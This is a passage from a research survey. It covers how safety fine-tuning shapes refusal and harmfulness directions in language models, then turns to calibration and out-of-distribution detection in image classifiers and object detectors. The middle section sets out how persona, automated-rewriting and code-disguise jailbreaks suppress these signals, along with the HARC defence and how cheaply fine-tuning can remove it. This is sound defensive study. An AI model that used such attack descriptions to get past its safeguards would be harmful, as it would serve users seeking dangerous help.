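where ‖QᵀR‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if one set lies entirely within the other. If safety had its own directions, alignment and harmful training should overlap most, because they push safety in opposite directions. That pair never had the strongest overlap in any layer of any of the five models.

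The same measure gave a similar result when applied to activations. In a test with 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, activations for maths and harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more than activations for the two harmful sets.

Overlapping directions are compatible with the separate clusters that Jain and colleagues found. Two groups of dots on a sheet of paper share the same two directions, yet a straight line can separate them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a given model can have directions that strongly affect refusal, but deny that such directions are specific to safety and remain stable when training continues.

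The weight measurements also differ, because the 2024 study compared ΔW with the old weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with changes from other training. A safety update could lie at right angles to the old weights and still share its directions with a maths update. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested output directions, while the evidence that ΔW responds mainly to unsafe requests concerns input directions. The claims contradict each other only if ΔW's new output directions are assumed to be reserved for safety. The later results make that assumption doubtful and strengthen the suspicion that other kinds of fine-tuning would use many of the same directions.

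### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Experiments with the artificial language can't separate these cases, because the safety data always paired unsafe requests with refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues raised the same problem in their conference slides about earlier work on clusters in language models, asking whether the clusters reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture.

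Their paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), used the same subtraction of averages as Arditi and colleagues, but at two positions. After the instruction, the subtraction gives the refusal direction, but at the instruction's last token it gives a different direction, which the researchers identified with harmfulness. They tested the causal effect of each direction by pushing activations along it. Pushing along the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

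Chua and colleagues measured both directions during successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B, including while the model was writing its response. The table summarizes their results for a late layer.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Automated rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
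| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

Only the code attack closely matches the fifth observation, because its prompt looks harmless on both measures. With the persona attack, the model registers the harm and answers anyway. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found a similar pattern in four open models. The contrast between harmful and benign requests stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins. So "the model treats a jailbreak as safe" is too simple as a general explanation, because it may describe how the model responds but not what it has recognized.

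The rewriting attack is hard to explain under any of the accounts here. Its prompts activate the refusal direction, yet the model complies. Either the signal is too weak to cause a refusal, or the decision also depends on something this direction doesn't capture.

Another puzzle is why strong harm and refusal signals during the response don't make the model stop. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggested a reason in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They found that safety training acts mostly on the first few output tokens. If a model starts to comply, little in its training pushes it back towards refusal, and a signal that appears after that may come too late to stop it.

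This "shallow alignment" also limits what the 2024 study's measurements of ΔW's input directions and of sensitivity can show, because the authors took them just before the first output token. It may also explain the odd "carried out" scores. If that test did supply the beginning of the forbidden answer, models trained with supervised fine-tuning often failed to refuse once an answer had begun, while models trained with unlearning usually still refused.

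### Tying recognition to refusal

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a defence based on this separation. It fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions together. For a harmful prompt, the coupling part of the loss is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal)),

where each p is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the relevant direction. The penalty disappears once both cosines reach the margin m. HARC applies the same penalty to the first 32 tokens of the response, so that harm can trigger refusal even if the model missed it in the prompt. Other parts of the loss train explicit refusals and keep answers to benign requests close to those of the original model.

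Chua and colleagues tested it with four jailbreak methods. The attacks' average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, the Llama model's refusal rate fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. It was weakest against the code attack, which still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama, down from 35.0%. The analysis predicts this, since coupling can't do much when neither signal is present.

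The same experiments offer a rough check on the 2024 ranking of training methods. On Llama, attacks succeeded less often on average against DPO (6.7%) than against supervised fine-tuning (15.7%), but the DPO model refused 48.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. On Qwen, attacks succeeded more often against DPO (32.4%) than against supervised fine-tuning (25.7%). The two methods used different training data, so this isn't a clean comparison, but DPO's advantage in the artificial language evidently doesn't carry over to every real model.

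HARC also worked on larger models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the code attack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers found a similar pattern on Qwen 2.5 72B. They did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC, and someone able to change the model's weights could undo it with about 160 harmful training examples.

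## Calibration and reliability in image recognition

Before the 2024 safety study, Dokania and his colleagues spent several years on a different problem, image classifiers that give wrong answers with high confidence. A driving system can slow down or alert a person when a prediction is doubtful, but this helps only if predictions made with low confidence are more likely to be wrong. The main papers are from 2020 to 2024, so their rankings of methods are out of date, although researchers still use the same basic measures.

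### Calibration error and temperature scaling

A classifier converts its raw scores for the labels into probabilities that add up to 1. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. In a well-calibrated classifier, confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving more weight to fuller bins:

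ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a network labels 100 images. One bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them (80%) are correct. The other holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them (65%) are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

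A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be bad. Pinto, Torr and Dokania point out in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) that if 70 of 100 test images belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class with a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number T before the network turns them into probabilities. With two labels and raw scores of 4 and 1, the confidence is about 0.95, and setting T = 2 lowers it to about 0.82. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose T after training, using labelled images kept out of the training set.

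Neural networks are usually overconfident, so T is usually above 1 and lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) trained a small extra network to choose T for each image. This cut the ECE of one CIFAR-100 classifier from 5.76% to 2.95%, while a single temperature cut it to 3.76%. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) develops this idea by setting T according to how a prediction's confidence ranks among others.

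### Focal loss

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tried to prevent overconfidence during training. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. It reaches zero only at p = 1, so training keeps raising p even after the network labels every training image correctly. Larger weights raise p, but they also raise confidence in wrong answers on new images. When the researchers trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the average test loss rose late in training, entirely because of misclassified images.

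Focal loss, which other researchers had introduced in 2017 for object detection, multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p grows:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

At γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. For the network's last layer, focal loss multiplies the gradient, which determines the size of each weight update, by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

With γ = 3, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by about 1.13 when the network gives the correct class a probability of p = 0.2, by 0.38 at p = 0.5 and by 0.004 at p = 0.9. Images that the network already labels correctly and confidently therefore have almost no effect on the weights.

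Mukhoti and his co-authors also derived a bound:

focal loss ≥ KL(q ‖ p̂) − γ H(p̂)

Here p̂ is the list of predicted probabilities, and q is the target, which gives the correct label a probability of 1. KL measures how far the prediction is from the target. H is entropy, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Because entropy is subtracted, a prediction can lower the right-hand side by moving closer to the target or by staying more spread out. This is only a partial explanation, since focal loss weakens the push towards certainty but is still lowest at p = 1.

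The best γ depends on p, so the authors varied it between images and during training, using γ = 5 when p was below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. In both cases g is close to 1 near the boundary, so images that the network gets badly wrong receive larger updates than under cross-entropy, and most others receive smaller ones. When γ is about 7 or higher, the gradient nearly vanishes by p = 0.5, and training stalls while the network is still uncertain.

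The table shows some of the results, as ECE in per cent. "Scaled" means after temperature scaling.

| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Focal loss | Focal loss, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52 | 3.42 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.35 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.41 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32 | 5.48 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
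| Text classifier, 20 Newsgroups | 17.92 | 2.39 | 6.92 | 2.19 |
| Text classifier, film reviews | 7.37 | 2.62 | 9.19 | 1.83 |

With temperature scaling, focal loss beat cross-entropy in all 11 combinations of network and dataset, though once by only 0.02 points. Its error rate stayed within two percentage points of cross-entropy's. But focal loss without scaling beat scaled cross-entropy in only three of the 11. A developer who could use only one of the two methods would usually have done better with temperature scaling, which takes far less work.

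Focal loss had a clearer advantage on out-of-distribution inputs. The researchers gave the CIFAR-10 classifiers photographs of house numbers and tested whether uncertainty scores distinguished these photographs from familiar images. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. For ResNet-110, focal loss raised AUROC from 61.7% to 90.8%, while temperature scaling lowered it slightly, to 59.7%. For a wider network that already scored 96.8%, focal loss added only 1.5 points.

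More recent work is only indirectly relevant to the choice between training losses and later corrections. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of corrections applied after training, shows that their ranking depends on the measure. For example, isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence using a fitted curve that never decreases, ranked fifth and eleventh by ECE in two of the benchmark's tables. In both tables it ranked eighteenth by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it made log loss worse on average.

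*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) gives another reason not to choose a method by ECE alone. It tested confidence scores for language models that interpret another model's activations. Four standard corrections brought the ECE of almost every score, including the least informative, close to zero, but the scores still differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. A new training loss therefore has to do more than lower ECE, since a correction that takes little compute can often do that.

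### Blended images and unfamiliar inputs

Mixup is a popular training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, the network has to give "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. In symbols, the program draws a random λ between 0 and 1 and trains on

x̄ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ȳ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Mixup, which trains a network on blended images and labels, usually improves accuracy. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *RegMixup* that it can also make unfamiliar images harder to distinguish from familiar ones. The network is almost never trained on an unblended image or a label with a probability of 1, so it learns to spread probability across classes even for ordinary images. If the entropy of its predictions is high for both familiar and unfamiliar images, entropy no longer separates them.

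Their remedy was to add the ordinary loss on the original image:

loss = CE(xᵢ, yᵢ) + η · CE(x̄, ȳ)

CE is cross-entropy, and η = 1 worked well. With Mixup alone, λ close to 0 or 1 works best, because heavily blended images look too unlike the real test images. When the network also trains on real images, blends near half and half work best. These blends look unlike anything in the dataset, and their labels are split between two classes, so the network learns to be uncertain about strange images and confident about real ones.

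These are the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14 | 76.60 | 96.00 | 86.44 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 81.68 | 87.53 | 84.02 |
| RegMixup | 97.46 | 83.13 | 96.72 | 90.19 |

Most of RegMixup's gain in AUROC over Mixup on the house numbers recovered what Mixup had lost. The benefits were smaller on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 76.6% with ordinary training to 77.7% with RegMixup, and AUROC on a set of difficult unfamiliar images rose from 56.0% to 57.1%, not far above guessing. RegMixup training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. An ensemble of five networks, which takes five times as much computation, detected unfamiliar images better than RegMixup in most of the CIFAR tests but worse on ImageNet.

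Pinto and colleagues also compared RegMixup with stable rank normalization, which Sanyal, Torr and Dokania presented in 2020. The latter method constrains a network's weights to control how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, and it reached 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Network design and adversarial attacks

Convolutional networks process an image with small filters that they apply at every position, while transformers use attention to combine information from distant parts. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size and attributed the transformer's better performance on out-of-distribution images to attention. Pinto and colleagues instead compared recent models from both families, each with its own best training recipe, and found that neither family was clearly better. The best transformer scored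 90.6% AUROC on unfamiliar images, and the best convolutional network 90.0%. When a digit and a photograph were each enough to predict the label, all 13 models, across both families, relied on the digit and fell to about 50% accuracy when it became random. Matching size and training, as the 2021 study did, helps to isolate the effect of attention, but comparing the best versions is more useful to someone choosing a model.

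Other papers from the group concern adversarial attacks, small changes to an input chosen to cause a mistake. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues found that networks that memorize wrongly labelled training images can still be accurate on ordinary test images but are more vulnerable to attack. They also found that removing the wrong labels isn't enough to make the networks robust. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later showed in theory that this kind of memorization can greatly increase vulnerability even when the true rule behind the data is robust.

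The usual defence against adversarial attacks is to train on attacked images, which takes much less computation if each attack is computed in a single step. But single-step training can cause "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger, multi-step attacks. To avoid this, de Jorge, Dokania and colleagues added random noise to the images before computing the attack in *Make Some Noise* (2022).

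### Detectors that can reject an image

A driving system has to find several things in one image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, also required it to accept or reject the image as a whole, so that a person could step in if the scene was too unlike the training data. Their rules were:

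- The detector should accept ordinary images and copies with mild or moderate fog, blur, noise or other corruption.
- It may reject severely corrupted copies without a penalty.
- It should reject images that contain none of the kinds of object it was meant to find.

For driving, they trained detectors on one collection of street scenes and tested them on 45,000 images from another, along with three corrupted copies of each image. They also included 110,000 images that the detectors were supposed to reject.

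An ordinary detector gives no confidence for a whole image, so the researchers calculated an image's uncertainty by averaging 1 minus the confidence of its three most confident detections. If those confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.2. On the driving data, this gave an AUROC of 97.3% for the detector Faster R-CNN. Averaging over all detections gave 84.1%, probably because a detector can return up to 100 boxes, most of them noise.

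The detector also needs a cut-off for rejection, but the development data contained no unfamiliar images, so the authors made substitutes by blacking out the labelled objects in ordinary images.

Calibration is also harder to define for a detector, because a box can have the right label and the wrong position. Oksuz and colleagues required confidence to match the share of correct detections multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes with the true ones. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If 80% of the detections in a bin are correct and the correct ones have an average overlap of 0.75, the confidence should be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) averages the gaps between confidence and this product over bins and classes.

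The overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores, for accepting and rejecting the right images, performance on ordinary images, and performance on corrupted ones, so it stays low if any of them is low. The best driving detector, ATSS, scored only 44.7 out of 100. It scored 85.8 for accepting and rejecting, and its calibration error on ordinary images was 8.8%. It was weak at detection itself, with an error, combining missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, of 53.2% on images from its own training collection, 71.5% on the new street scenes and 81.5% on their corrupted copies.

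Even the rejection score may overstate performance, because the images to reject came from general photographs, wildlife pictures and house numbers, which mostly look nothing like a road. A more realistic danger is an ordinary street with one unexpected object in it. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024), by de Jorge, Dokania and colleagues, inserts such objects into street scenes to test networks that label every pixel.

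### Corrections after training and special losses

By 2024, several research groups had designed training losses to improve the calibration of detectors and reported large gains over temperature scaling. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues argued that these comparisons were unfair because earlier studies had often fitted temperature scaling on images from a different dataset, where confidence and accuracy are related differently.

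They tested this with D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on COCO, a dataset of everyday objects. Its calibration error was 12.8 on the measure those studies used, compared with 8.7 for Cal-DETR, a version with a special loss. Isotonic regression fitted on another dataset raised the original detector's error slightly, to 14.2, but fitting it on held-out COCO images reduced the error to 1.3.

Undertraining had also affected the comparison. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the published errors were 13.8 for D-DETR, the ordinary detector, and 8.4 for Cal-DETR. When the authors trained both for longer on larger images, D-DETR had the lower error, at 2.9 against 4.0.

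Kuzucu and colleagues then proposed a stricter measure, under which the confidence of each detection should equal its overlap with the true object, or 0 if there is no such object. They tested isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which changes a confidence p to

σ(a · σ⁻¹(p) + b).

σ⁻¹ turns the confidence back into a raw score, a and b stretch and shift it, and σ turns it into a confidence again. Temperature scaling has no shift b. The table gives calibration errors on the new measure, in per cent. The special-loss row shows the best of the tested methods for each dataset.

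| Method | COCO | Everyday objects, other dataset | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| Best special loss | 11.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 17.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The corrections clearly improved calibration on images like those used to fit them and on images with artificial fog. On everyday objects from another dataset, they made calibration slightly worse. That is a serious limitation for a car that will meet conditions its developers didn't sample.

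These results are strong evidence that the special losses of the time weren't worth using alone. But the comparison left the special-loss detectors uncorrected, so it doesn't show that training losses are pointless. The focal loss results suggest that a good loss and a correction can work better together. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on finding tiny people in infrared drone images, cites the 2024 results and argues that a special loss is worthwhile only if it targets something that rescaling can't recover. Its own loss targets the rule for deciding which detections count as correct, since the usual overlap measure is unreliable for very small objects.

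Better-calibrated confidence scores also don't help a detector find more objects. After isotonic regression, D-DETR's combined detection error was 56.8% on clear Cityscapes images and 69.5% in fog, almost the same as without the correction. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that both the 2023 and 2024 papers set their confidence thresholds on images from the training conditions and kept them when conditions changed, so neither can guarantee how many objects a detector will miss in bad weather.
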